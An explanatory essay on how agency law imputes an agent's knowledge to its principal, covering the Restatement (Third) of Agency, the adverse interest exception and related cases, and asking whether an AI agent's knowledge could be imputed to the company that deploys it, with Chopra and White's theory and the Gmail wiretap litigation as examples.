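# Imputing an AI agent's knowledge to its principal under agency law

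## How the law charges a principal with what its agent knows

Agency law governs people and companies that act through others. A company can sign a contract or inspect a building only through someone, so the law must settle when that person's acts and knowledge count as the company's own. The rule for knowledge, called imputation, charges a person or company with notice of certain facts known to whoever acts for it, even if nobody passed the facts on. Courts developed the rule for human agents such as brokers, solicitors and company officers. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that it should also cover what a company's software knows.

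### The parties and the rule

The usual starting point in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Because it is not a statute, courts follow it only where they find it persuasive, and they have reached different conclusions on one of the points below.

*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (American Law Institute, 2006) defines agency, in section 1.01, as a fiduciary relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for it and under its control, and the agent consents. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Kleinberger (2011) explains that a legal agent may be an individual or an organisation. A computer program cannot be one, because the Restatement's comments class it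 as an instrumentality, or tool. A third party is anyone outside the relationship whose rights against the principal are in question.

Notice is broader than knowledge. A person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received a formal notification of it, or owe someone a duty that requires knowing it. Section 5.03 covers only the first two. If the agent "knows or has reason to know" a fact, and knowing it is material to the agent's duties to the principal, the principal has notice of it too, even if the agent never passed it on. The two exceptions are when the agent owes someone else a duty not to disclose the fact to the principal, and when the agent is acting adversely to the principal, as section 5.04 defines it.

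The rule can apply to purchases as ordinary as roof shingles. In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), which the American Law Institute summarises, homeowners had hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms of sale, including an arbitration clause, on the packages, which the roofers opened. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that notice to the roofers was notice to the homeowners, so the homeowners could not plead ignorance of the terms.

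### A hidden lien and a forged Vermeer

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, in effect its chief drafter. While it was still being drafted, *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explained the rule through two invented transactions. Both would have the same outcome under the final text.

In the first, Isabella hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard finds a property that belongs to Henry. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that Maisie holds a lien on the land (a creditor's claim secured by the property) that she never entered in the public records. He keeps quiet and completes the purchase. If Isabella had known of the lien, she would have taken the land subject to it. Imputation treats her as if she had known, so Maisie can enforce her lien against the land. Without imputation, Maisie may have no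 remedy. She took no part in the sale, and she has no relationship with Bernard that would oblige him to protect her interests.

DeMott argues that Maisie's failure to record her lien would not have helped Isabella if Isabella had known the truth herself, and it is hard to see why it should help her when only Bernard knew. Isabella can sue Bernard for her loss, since an agent ordinarily has a duty to tell the principal about facts of this kind.

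In the second transaction, Bernard sells a painting for Isabella. He tells the buyer, Junius, that it is a Vermeer, though he knows it is a skilful nineteenth-century forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine. Fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knows to be false, so Junius can sue Bernard whether or not Isabella is liable. Imputing Bernard's knowledge to Isabella makes her liable for the fraud too, and she may be better able to pay damages. Junius can also seek to undo the sale, returning the painting and recovering the price. Only Isabella can provide that remedy, because she was the party to the contract and has the proceeds.

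Junius has other claims against Isabella that do not depend on imputation. Bernard's statement may count as a warranty, a contractual promise that the painting is what he said it was, and a seller is liable for breaching a warranty whether or not anyone knew the truth. But a warranty claim does not carry the punitive damages that a fraud claim may. Imputation therefore increases what Junius could recover here, whereas in the lien example there would be no claim without it.

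As in these cases, the agent usually knows something unwelcome to the principal. Occasionally imputation helps the principal, for instance when the law requires reasonable action and the facts known to the agent show that the action was reasonable. Imputation can also defeat a claim that the principal brings. If Bernard had been buying the painting for Junius, his knowledge of the forgery would count as Junius's, and Junius would lose his fraud claim against Isabella.

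Imputation differs from respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs) that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. Respondeat superior transfers liability for conduct, while imputation transfers notice of a fact and leaves the consequences of that notice to another body of law, such as property or fraud. Respondeat superior also applies only to employees, whom the Restatement defines as agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work, whereas section 5.03 applies to all legal agents. If Isabella's chauffeur carelessly runs someone over, she is liable as his employer regardless of what he knew. In the lien example, imputation alone settles the matter, and Maisie need not show that anyone committed a tort against her. Both rules come up in cases of employee fraud, because knowledge is an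 element of that tort. DeMott (2012) observed in *Further Perspectives on Corporate Wrongdoing, In Pari Delicto, and Auditor Malpractice* that many courts, but not all, distinguish between the two rules.

### What the agent has to know, and where the agent learned it

An agent has reason to know a fact when a reasonable person would infer it from the information the agent holds. DeMott gives the example of Dora, who is selling a building for Henry and notices small piles of sawdust around its foundation. She knows that sawdust suggests termites, but she looks no further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. Dora has reason to know that the building probably has termites, and the law charges Henry with the same notice. If only actual knowledge counted, agents would have an incentive to stop looking as soon as they saw signs of a problem. English judges in marine insurance cases call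 this state of mind "blind-eye knowledge".

Suppose instead that Dora never visits the building, so she has no sawdust to reason from. Perhaps she still *should know* about the termites, because she owed Henry a duty to inspect, but section 5.03 does not impute that kind of notice to him. Henry may still be liable to the buyer if he himself owed the buyer an inspection and left it to Dora, because her failure to inspect leaves his own duty unperformed. If he had no such duty, he is in a better position than if Dora had seen the sawdust and looked no further.

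The law does not charge a principal with a fact that a human agent once knew but no longer remembered when acting for the principal. In *Constant v. University of Rochester* (1889), an attorney had handled an unrecorded mortgage for one client and later acted for the university in a transaction involving the same property. He handled so many such transactions that the New York judges thought he had probably forgotten the earlier mortgage. They required clear proof that he had it in mind during the later transaction. Other courts presume that agents still remember what they learned recently. DeMott prefers this presumption, and her reasoning seems right. Forgetting is convenient once the consequences of remembering are clear, and an outsider can hardly prove what someone else remembered.

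Older English cases treat where the agent learned a fact as important. In *Société Générale de Paris v. Tramways Union* (1884), a solicitor read a will and a related agreement to the family on the day of a funeral. A relative who was there, the secretary of a company, learned from the reading that somebody held a security interest over shares in the company. The court held that the company had no notice, since the secretary was not representing it at the funeral. The chapter *Of Notice To An Agent Part 2* in an old contracts treatise describes a similar limit in the marine insurance case of *Blackburn v. Vigors*. The plaintiffs' first brokers knew something the plaintiffs did not, and the plaintiffs then insured a ship in good faith through different brokers. The House of Lords held that the first brokers' knowledge counted against the plaintiffs only in the matter those brokers were handling.

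American courts mostly ask whether the fact is material to the agent's present duties, regardless of where the agent learned it. In the words of the second Restatement (1958), "the mind of the agent cannot be divided into compartments". DeMott adds that people choose agents partly for what they have learned elsewhere, so it would be odd for a principal to have the benefit of that experience without the burden. But courts in Alabama and Minnesota have required that the agent acquire the knowledge within the scope of the agency. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion in the shingles case uses similar language, although this did not affect the outcome because the roofers were plainly at work. The English position may not hold either. DeMott doubts that a modern English court would be as lenient if the company had assured a lender that no such interest in its shares existed.

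In American law, the way an agent learned something consistently prevents imputation only when the agent learned it in confidence. If a lawyer learns something in confidence from one client, the lawyer's other clients are not charged with notice of it. A North Carolina court likewise declined to impute to an employer what its company physician knew from employees' medical confidences.

Finally, the law does not generally charge an agent with what its principal knows. Suppose the Vermeer example were reversed, so that Isabella knows about the forgery and Bernard honestly believes the painting is genuine. Bernard has not committed fraud. If he had to answer for what Isabella knew, every agent would be at risk whenever the principal had more information. Isabella is still liable for her own deception because she let Bernard say what she knew was false, much as if she had handed Junius a printed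 catalogue that she knew contained its author's honest mistake. Some statutes have led courts to depart from this rule. Federal law forbids debt collectors to contact a consumer who they know has a lawyer, and in 2000 a New York federal court held that a creditor's knowledge of the lawyer could count as the collector's. Otherwise creditors could defeat the statute by not telling their collectors about the lawyer.

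### When the agent acts against the principal

Section 5.04 blocks imputation when the agent acts adversely to the principal, "intending to act solely for the agent's own purposes or those of another person". Mixed motives do not block imputation. If Bernard, in the lien example, says nothing because he fears Isabella will call off the purchase and he will lose his commission, he has behaved selfishly. The law still charges Isabella with what he knew, because he got her the land she wanted and his silence was a predictable result of the way she had agreed to pay him.

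Now suppose that Henry bribes Bernard to keep quiet. On DeMott's analysis, Bernard's knowledge is not imputed to Isabella, because the inducement came from outside the relationship and her own instructions and incentives do not explain his silence. The contrast is persuasive as a matter of fairness, but the word "solely" makes the result in the bribery case less certain, because even a bribed Bernard obtains the property for Isabella. A court that insisted on complete disloyalty might find that he was still serving her in part.

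Some courts apply the adverse interest exception only when the agent has wholly abandoned the principal's interests. Under the comment to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, last updated in August 2026, the agent must generally "completely abandon the principal's interests and act entirely for his own purposes". The law firm Perkins Coie reports that in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court likewise required the agent to have "totally abandoned" the principal's interests.

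Even an agent's total disloyalty does not always protect the principal. Section 5.04 restores imputation where it is necessary to protect "a third party who dealt with the principal in good faith". Isabella therefore remains answerable to Junius even if Bernard was secretly working with the forger, because Junius dealt with her through an agent she had chosen and held out as hers. Maisie had no dealings with Isabella, so this protection does not help Maisie in the bribery case.

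The leading recent illustration involves far larger sums. Ron Chan, the founder and chief executive of the education company ChinaCast, allegedly moved $120 million of its assets to accounts that he and his allies controlled, while assuring investors that nobody had raised concerns about its cash. The trial court dismissed the shareholders' securities fraud claim against the company, reasoning that a man looting his employer was not acting for it. On appeal McKeown (2015), in *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation*, writing for the Ninth Circuit and taking the allegations as true, reversed. The shareholders had relied on statements that Chan made with the company's apparent authority, meaning that it had led them reasonably to believe he spoke for it. His intent to defraud was therefore the company's. The company was by then too poor to pay for a full defence of the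 appeal. (McKeown also ran the two doctrines together, introducing "the rule of imputation" with a quotation about employers' liability for torts.)

The law also still imputes a disloyal agent's knowledge to the principal if the principal ratifies what the agent did or knowingly keeps a benefit from it. The Ninth Circuit instruction includes a further optional passage for cases where the disloyal agent was the principal's only representative.

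Courts disagree most when the company itself sues. After a fraud by senior managers, new management or a bankruptcy trustee often sues the auditors who failed to catch it. The auditors answer that the managers' knowledge was the company's, and that a wrongdoer cannot recover from a party that is no more at fault than it is. DeMott pointed out that New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania had adopted three different rules within a few years. New Jersey let a claim against negligent auditors proceed, New York barred such claims, and Pennsylvania allowed the defence only to auditors who had dealt in good faith. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, argued that outside advisers had historically won these cases and that the Third Restatement may have unsettled the law.

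### Why charge the principal at all

One of the two oldest explanations for imputation is the fiction that principal and agent are one person, so what one knows, the other knows. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, traced agency law to this fiction. It fits the law poorly because principal and agent owe each other duties, confidential facts are not imputed, and the principal's knowledge is not imputed to the agent. DeMott allows that a subtler version of the fiction can survive some of these objections. For example, a basketball team scores when a player does, although a player does not score whenever the team does. Dalley wrote in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011) that the fiction "has no supporters today".

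Joseph Story, the nineteenth-century judge and treatise writer, relied instead on a presumption that agents tell their principals what they should. Most agents probably do, and an outsider would have difficulty proving it in a given case. The presumption also explains the confidentiality exception, since an agent who must not report a fact presumably has not reported it. But a real presumption would give way to proof, whereas Isabella loses to Maisie even if she can show conclusively that Bernard told her nothing.

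A third approach asks who should bear the risk, without pretending that the principal knew what the agent knew. Dalley argues that a person who chooses to do business through an agent, and takes the benefits, must also take the foreseeable consequences. The Restatement's comment to section 5.03 adds that imputation gives principals an incentive to choose agents and delegate to them carefully. Marin Scordato, in *Evidentiary Surrogacy and Risk Allocation*, published in the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law (2004), blamed much of the doctrine's complexity on courts' attempts to serve both Story's purpose and this one. Risk allocation explains why proof of the agent's silence is no defence. It explains the bribe less well, because bribery is a foreseeable risk of sending an agent to negotiate.

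DeMott's own argument explains the bribe case better. Many principals would rather not be told what their agents know, and they can say so outright or imply it by paying on commission. If ignorance protected them, they could keep the profits when a deal went well and disown the agent's guilty knowledge when one went badly. Maisie and Junius could almost never prove such an understanding, and imputation means they don't have to. When an outsider has bribed the agent to stay silent, the principal had no part in the arrangement, so there is no reason to suspect the principal of collusion.

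The argument is weakest for a principal who wanted to hear everything, hired carefully and built a good reporting system, but the law still charges that principal with what its agent knows. DeMott accepts that this can look unfair, and defends it partly by arguing that a fixed rule is simpler to apply than an inquiry into fault. She thinks the case for imputation is at least as strong for organisations, where those in charge could otherwise keep bad news among employees who never meet the customer.

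## When a program can be said to know a fact

Imputation needs an agent who knows something or has reason to know it. In the lien example, Bernard knew about Maisie's claim. If a company gives Bernard's job to software, there may be no person who ever knew, and then there is nothing to impute unless the software itself can know things. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, a 2005 artificial intelligence conference paper, Chopra and White asked when an "artificial agent" (their term for an AI agent) knows a proposition, and when the law can attribute that knowledge to its principal. They returned to both questions in the third chapter of *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*.

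### From a phone in the pocket to four conditions

The book's analysis starts from an example by the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a passer-by asks a man in the street whether he knows the time, and he says yes before reaching for his phone. Chopra gives variations in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, a blog post that quotes the book. People say they know a friend's number when only their phone holds it, and a bystander might point to the man with the phone and say that he knows what time it is. In each case people treat the information as known because someone can easily access and use it, whether or not it is in that person's head.

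The man's "yes" could just be a polite way of agreeing to look. The bystander's remark is harder to explain this way, because the bystander isn't agreeing to anything. But both examples show only that a person can know something stored outside the head, since nobody says that the phone knows the time. To extend the argument to machines, Chopra and White need the further claim that knowledge is "a bundle of capacities, functional abilities, and dispositions". If calling someone knowledgeable only describes what they can do and tend to do with information, a program with the same abilities also qualifies.

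On this view, an AI agent knows a proposition if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the agent has ready access to its content;
3. the agent can use that content to perform its function; and
4. the agent gained its access through a reliable process.

Chopra illustrates the conditions with the claim that Amazon knows his shipping address. The first condition is that the address is correct. If he had mistyped it, Amazon would have an address on file but would not know his.

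A system lacks ready access to a fact if it could reach it only through an impractical amount of computing. Amazon's website software can look the address up in a database. If it could recover the address only through an impractically long computation, nobody would say that Amazon knew it.

The condition about use excludes data that a program holds but cannot use. Amazon's software can send books to the address. If it had only a photograph of an envelope with the address on it, and could not read the photograph, it would hold the address but could not send anything there.

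The last condition excludes entries that are true only by luck. Amazon met it because its code for processing forms was reasonably free of bugs, checked the data and passed it uncorrupted to the database. If a fault had instead filled the field with random characters that happened to match Chopra's address, the entry would be true, accessible and usable, but Amazon still wouldn't know the address. Chopra and White take this condition from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a true belief counts as knowledge when it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs.

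An older definition treats knowledge as justified true belief. In an answer on a philosophy website, Rapaport (2014) explained how a computer could meet this definition. It could count as believing a true proposition if its database contained the proposition, and as justified if it had deduced the proposition from stored axioms. Chopra and White's version suits commercial software better, since a shop's website copies an address from a form without deducing anything. Their version also replaces belief with access and use. This makes the test easier to apply, because a court can examine a database more easily than a belief, but it invites the objection that Chopra and White are defining something other than knowledge.

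### The charge of anthropomorphism

Chopra's *Artificial Agents and the Law* lists questions that audiences often ask him, including whether it abuses language to say that a program knows something, and "Who is doing the knowing?" The law professor Ryan Calo raised a similar objection in a 2012 online symposium on the book. According to Chopra's *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents*, Calo suggested that the book was engaged in primitive anthropomorphism and said he didn't know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer.

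Calo criticised the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and aims to it. Someone playing chess against a computer takes this stance when she thinks the program wants to protect its queen. She could in principle work out its next move from the code, but not in time to play. In *Artificial Agents*, an earlier conference paper, Chopra and White had applied the stance to contracts. A shopping website that emails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records does the work of a telephone clerk, and they did not see how courts could judge such cases without taking the intentional stance. Sartor (2009) argued similarly that the cognitive states of software matter legally when users let it act on its own knowledge without reviewing its choices.

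Chopra called Calo's post a misreading and asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars, and whether hammers can drive. This is a good reply to anyone who would put robots and hammers in the same legal category, but it does not show that robots know things. A thermostat also differs from a hammer, and it arguably meets all four conditions for knowing the room's temperature, which shows how little the test demands. Chopra and White can probably accept that result, since nobody's rights depend on whether a thermostat knows the temperature.

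None of the conditions for knowing a fact mentions consciousness or feeling. *Schrödinger's Robot* (Kerr 2019) argues that robots can gain observational knowledge of people through reliable processes without being sentient. James Grimmelmann's blog post *Complex Systems and Law* (2012) points out that the law has never required a theory of consciousness before dealing with human beings. The law insists on "holding people accountable, rather than amygdalas" (a part of the brain), and it treats corporations in much the same way.

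More recent systems make the intentional stance more useful. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) asked an AI agent to build a web server with user authentication, and obstructed it in fifty trials with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent did not always finish, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never simply repeated a failed command. This behavior is a good reason to describe the agent as having aims, but a weaker reason to say that it knows any particular fact, which one would have to check fact by fact.

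Gervais and Nay also answer the philosopher John Searle, who held that any meaning in a computer's states derives from its human designers. They reply that the law has never required more than derived meaning, since a corporation's intentions are also derived. They quote Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who take the contrary view that AI programs are like agents that create risks but lack intentions.

*Legal Personhood for “Autonomous Artificial Agents”* (2012), a blog post whose author had not yet read the book, makes the more fundamental objection that concepts such as consciousness and intentionality belong to humans and, to a limited extent, other animals, and that applying them to machines is wrong even as a metaphor. The post quotes Chopra's reply that he refused to treat human intentionality as "some sort of singularity in the natural order".

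A lawyer could avoid this dispute by treating "know" as a technical term, but the phone example would then be less persuasive, because it relies on how people ordinarily speak. The legal argument requires the intentional stance only as a method, but Chopra did not want to confine himself to the technical use of "know". When the law professor Kenneth Anderson asked whether the stance was only a heuristic, Chopra replied that it was a method and also a way of investigating intentionality in general.

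### A termite report and a language model

Chopra and White wrote before today's large language models, so applying their conditions to one goes beyond their work. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An AI agent built on such a model also has a working context, which is the text it is processing during a task, and often tools such as a search function.

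Suppose Henry, who was selling the building with sawdust around its foundation, replaces Dora with an AI agent that answers buyers' questions. An inspector has found termites in the building and written a report.

If the report is in the agent's context when a buyer asks about the building's condition, all four conditions hold. The finding is true, the agent can use it immediately to answer the question, and it came from a competent inspector through an ordinary upload. The conditions would be less clearly met if the report were one page among thousands and the agent often overlooked such pages.

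Now suppose the report is in Henry's company database, which the agent can search. This case is closest to the phone in the pocket. If a search for the building's address brings up the report within seconds, the agent knows about the termites even if it never runs the search. If someone filed the report under the wrong address, or the agent has no permission to open it, the agent probably doesn't know. Chopra and White's *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* likewise emphasised what an agent is "both able and empowered to do" with information.

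This result is hard to reconcile with how the law treats people. An employee with a key to the filing cabinet does not know everything in it. The judges in *Constant* wanted clear proof that the attorney still had the earlier mortgage in mind. Under the four conditions, he would have known about the mortgage if he could have pulled the old file in a minute. Software can quickly search a database for every question, which may be a good reason to be stricter with it. But that only supports saying that the agent *should* have known, which is not enough for section 5.03.

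Suppose instead that the agent has no access to the report, but the model's training text included a local newspaper story about the infestation. The model repeats the details when a prompt mentions the story's headline, but leaves them out when a buyer asks whether the building has pests. The agent then has partial access at best, and cannot use the fact in its ordinary work. Reliability is also doubtful, because training text contains false stories as well as true ones, so it depends largely on how often the model is right about such matters. The better view is that the agent does not know about the termites when it answers the buyer. If the buyer later finds a prompt that produces the story, that shows the weights contain the information in some form, but not that the agent could have used it during the sale.

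Other definitions of knowledge might give a different answer. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked whether the language model GPT-4 truly knows that the Earth is round. They formalised several standard philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models, surveyed 100 professional philosophers, and found that researchers on language models understand knowledge inconsistently.

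Finally, suppose the agent tells a buyer that the inspector found no termites. The agent cannot know this, because it is false. But if the inspector's report was in its context, the agent may have met the conditions for knowing about the termites even while denying them. Henry could reply that an agent that gets the answer wrong with the report available evidently cannot use it. That reply would be persuasive if the agent failed consistently, but much less so if it failed once. If the agent instead had no information and invented a claim that the building had termites, it would be right by luck, and the reliability condition would exclude knowledge.

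### How ready access must be, and inferences not yet drawn

These examples depend largely on "ready access", a phrase that Chopra concedes has no fixed threshold. Access can be more or less ready, both physically and computationally, and what counts as knowledge depends on how strict one is about each. His post begins with a much stricter standard, by which the man with the phone does not know the time. It comes from Georges Dreyfus's account of Tibetan monks, who memorise scriptures because knowing where to find a passage is not enough.

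The phrase "ready access" does not settle intermediate cases, such as a search that takes an hour or costs a thousand dollars. A court could make it more definite by asking whether the agent could have found the fact in time for its task. An hour's search might then count as ready access for an agent preparing a sale over several weeks, but not for one answering a telephone call. This test would fit section 5.03, under which imputation already depends on whether the fact is material to the agent's duties. But a company could still reduce what its software is considered to know by keeping disorganized records.

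The four conditions define knowing, but section 5.03 also covers what an agent has reason to know. Suppose Henry's agent has two documents in its context, a note about piles of sawdust around the foundation and a manual explaining that sawdust suggests termites, but has not connected them. An agent that holds the premises may not know the conclusion. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper on modelling what agents believe, gives the example of two machines that know the rules of chess and wrongly conclude that they must therefore know whether White can force a win. Even the fastest foreseeable computers could not search every line of play. Chopra and White's requirement of ready access excludes the answer from the machines' knowledge for the same reason.

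The sawdust is different because the conclusion is easy to infer. If that inference counts as ready access, the agent already knows that the building probably has termites, and the test covers part of what the law calls reason to know. If it doesn't count, the agent still has reason to know, because a reasonable person with the same two documents would suspect termites. Either knowledge or reason to know would satisfy section 5.03, if the section applied to software.

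The choice matters more when software and a reasonable person would draw different inferences. An AI agent might be able to compare thousands of repair invoices and detect within seconds an infestation that no human reader would notice. If it has not yet compared them, it still knows about the infestation on a generous reading of ready access, although a reasonable person would not have inferred it. Another AI agent might miss a connection that any estate agent would make, and so have reason to know a fact without knowing it.

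Reason to know is easier to prove than actual knowledge when an agent overlooks the obvious. A court would have to establish what information the system held and what a reasonable person would have inferred from it, but not whether the system drew the inference itself. The court would still need to decide when a system "holds" information, and Chopra and White's conditions on access and reliability could help even if it rejected the rest of their theory.

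## How the program's knowledge would become the company's

A program that knows about a lien owns no property, and suing it would achieve nothing. Its knowledge matters in law only if it counts as someone else's. Chopra and White therefore propose treating the program as the legal agent of the company that deploys it, so that what it learns in the course of its task counts as the company's knowledge.

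### Legal agency without legal personhood

Chopra explained the proposal to computer scientists in *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, a magazine article published before the book. He began with a contract problem: when a shopping program and a seller's program agree on a price, both owners may be unaware of the terms, yet contract law expects two parties who have reached agreement. Lawyers can call the program a tool, like a telephone, as long as its owner fixed the terms in advance. That description is less convincing when the program negotiates terms that its owner never saw and might have refused.

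Chopra proposes giving the program authority, as a company does with a human sales agent. Only contracts within that authority would bind the company. As with human agents, the law could also attribute to the company what the program learns during its transactions, such as customer information.

None of this requires the program to be a legal person, meaning an entity with its own rights and obligations that can typically own property, sue and be sued. Chopra wrote in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* that "plain old legal agency without legal personhood will do just fine", although the title of his 2014 essay in The Nation a week earlier, *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, suggests otherwise. His precedent was Roman slaves, who were not persons in law but could make contracts for their masters. He acknowledged that most legal systems now require a legal agent to be a person,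 which is a serious obstacle to the proposal.

Chopra and White (2004) concluded that treating programs as legal persons was neither necessary nor desirable to account for the contracts they make. Gervais and Nay take a similar view of current AI systems, calling them "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to human principals.

Imputation in particular does not seem to require that the agent be a person. Maisie enforced her lien against Isabella's land, and she needed nothing from Bernard except the fact that he knew. The exceptions to the rule are harder to apply to a program, because they depend on the agent's duties and purposes as well as its knowledge.

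### Adding up what a company knows

Section 5.03 concerns what a particular agent knows. In a large company, though, two employees may each know only part of an important fact. The best-known American case on combining what employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit.

On thirty-one occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions above that amount. The bank reported none of McDonough's transactions until it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of thirty-one felonies but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

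The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow a conviction merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that corporations divide knowledge among employees when they divide the work, and so cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all of it.

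Under the ruling, adding up employees' knowledge was not enough to establish guilt, because the crime also required willfulness. The jury had to find that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". Ordinary imputation would probably have been enough without any adding up. The head tellers knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the bank's reporting obligations, and a former teller testified that one of them had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

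Collective knowledge could matter more for a company that runs several programs. Suppose one program reads suppliers' loan documents and knows that a lender has a claim on a machine with a certain serial number. Another knows that the company is about to buy the machine with that number. A court could impute each fact to the company under Section 5.03, but neither program knows that the company is about to buy a machine that a lender may seize. The court can find that the company knew this only by combining the two facts.

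The argument for combining a company's records is in one way stronger than the argument for combining what the bank's tellers knew, since comparing two databases may take a single query, whereas tellers need training and time to share what they know. But without some limit, the law would treat a company as knowing everything that any combination of its records implied. A limit based on how much effort combining the records would take seems sensible, much like the requirement of ready access for a single program.

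Confidentiality law sets another limit. In a passage from the book, Chopra's *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations* notes that confidentiality duties can prevent an agent's knowledge from passing up to the company. "Horizontal information barriers", such as medical privacy obligations, can also prevent a court from combining what different parts of the company know. If an insurer's claims software reads medical records that its sales software may not see, the insurer should not be charged with knowing a customer's diagnosis when it sells that customer a policy.

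Courts should give less weight to a barrier that a company builds only to stay ignorant. The First Circuit did not accept the bank's internal divisions as an excuse, and a company can restrict a program's access far more easily than it can reorganise a department.

### Email that no human read

Chopra and White's main application is email scanning. When Google introduced Gmail in 2004, it chose advertisements by scanning the text of messages. Grand Text Auto's *No Worries, It's Just Processing* (2004) quotes the reassurance offered at the time: "It's not that Google is peeking… It's computers doing processing."

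The American government had used the same defence earlier. In 1995, after hackers routed attacks through Harvard University's email system, federal prosecutors obtained a wiretap order to inspect all email on the university's network. According to Chopra's essay in The Nation, the US attorney said the inspection did not violate users' privacy because programs had done the scanning. Chopra adds that the National Security Agency gave Americans a similar reassurance in 2013.

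Chopra calls this defence an "automation screen". The company profits from what its program extracts from people's messages, but denies responsibility because no employee saw them. The Register (2004) had warned that not counting computer analysis as a search would set a dangerous precedent, which police and intelligence agencies would exploit.

Chopra and White reply that a program with access to personal data can process it or pass it on. That ability threatens privacy, and it is also why the program meets their conditions for knowing the data. If the program is the company's legal agent, the company knows the data too, and cannot defend itself by saying that no human looked. In their paper on Gmail, they predicted that such knowledge would be more likely to be imputed to companies as language processing improved. The prediction is reasonable, since a program that can summarise an email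 more plausibly knows what the email is about than one that only matches its words to advertisements.

A friend of Chopra's objected that people tolerate sniffer dogs at airports because a dog's sniff is less intrusive than an officer searching their luggage. On this view, people are bothered by what the officer learns, and a dog that reacted to a bag with no officer present would trouble hardly anyone. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note on foreign-intelligence surveillance, similarly argues that the validity of automated surveillance should depend first on whether humans can observe the results.

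Chopra answered with the example of a robotic dog that detects cocaine on a bag and alerts a facial recognition system. Other programs then close the owner's bank accounts and immobilise his car, all without human involvement. This is a good answer to the claim that automated scanning is harmless until a person sees the results. But the machines' actions cause the harm, and a legislature could regulate those actions without deciding what the machines know.

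### What the Wiretap Act requires

In the Nation essay, Chopra argued that Gmail advertising would violate the federal Wiretap Act, which prohibits the intentional interception of communications, if the scanning program were Google's legal agent. He reasoned that the program's scanning would then be an interception and that the law would attribute its knowledge of the emails to Google. He relied on "respondeat superior" to transfer both the program's activities and its knowledge, although transferring the knowledge would require imputation.

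The Act defines "intercept" as the "acquisition of the contents" of a communication through an "electronic, mechanical, or other device". Nobody has to read or understand the message, so a company can intercept an email with a machine that knows nothing. The interception must be intentional, but the intention can come from the people at Google who chose to deploy the scanner. A separate provision prohibits using illegally intercepted contents if the person using them knows, or has reason to know, where they came from. Google's own staff could supply that knowledge.

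Gmail users and people who had corresponded with them sued under the Act, and Google (2013) moved to dismiss. A news report, *Google Must Face Most Claims in Gmail Wiretap Lawsuit* (2013), quotes a court filing in which Google described the scanning as "completely automated" and said it "involves no human review". Google's legal arguments were that the scanning fell under an exception for equipment used in the ordinary course of business, and that the plaintiffs had consented to it.

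Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments at that stage of *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013). She read the business exception as covering only interceptions that help transmit messages or are incidental to transmitting them. The exception therefore did not apply if, as the plaintiffs alleged, Google scanned emails to build user profiles and target advertising, using devices separate from those that delivered the mail or filtered spam.

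A Senate report that Google cited came closest to supporting the automation defence. It said that providers may need to monitor transmissions to route and manage them, and that such monitoring was not prohibited because it did "not involve humans listening in on voice conversations". Koh read the passage as protecting monitoring that helps to run the service, not as a general exemption for machines.

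On consent, Koh found that Google's terms and privacy policies did not clearly tell users that it would intercept their emails for these purposes. Google also argued that people without Gmail accounts had consented simply by exchanging emails with Gmail users. Koh rejected this reading because it "would eviscerate the rule against interception", the law firm Alston & Bird reports. Google did win on one California claim, which required a "confidential" communication. Inside Privacy's *Court Denies Google's Motion to Dismiss Gmail Wiretap Claims* explains that Koh held that an email is not confidential by nature because the recipient has a copy and can easily forward it.

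The ruling did not establish that Google had broken the law, because on a motion to dismiss a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. According to the same court's *Matera v. Google Inc.* (2016), Koh refused in March 2014 to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class, because consent had to be examined person by person, and the remaining plaintiffs dropped their claims that May and July. In *Matera*, people who had never had Gmail accounts brought similar claims, and Koh again refused to dismiss the claim under the Wiretap Act.

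The litigation therefore gives some support to Chopra's conclusion but little to his reasoning. The plaintiffs overcame the automation defence without having to show that the program knew anything or was Google's legal agent. The ruling depended on why Google had acquired the contents and whether anyone had agreed to it.

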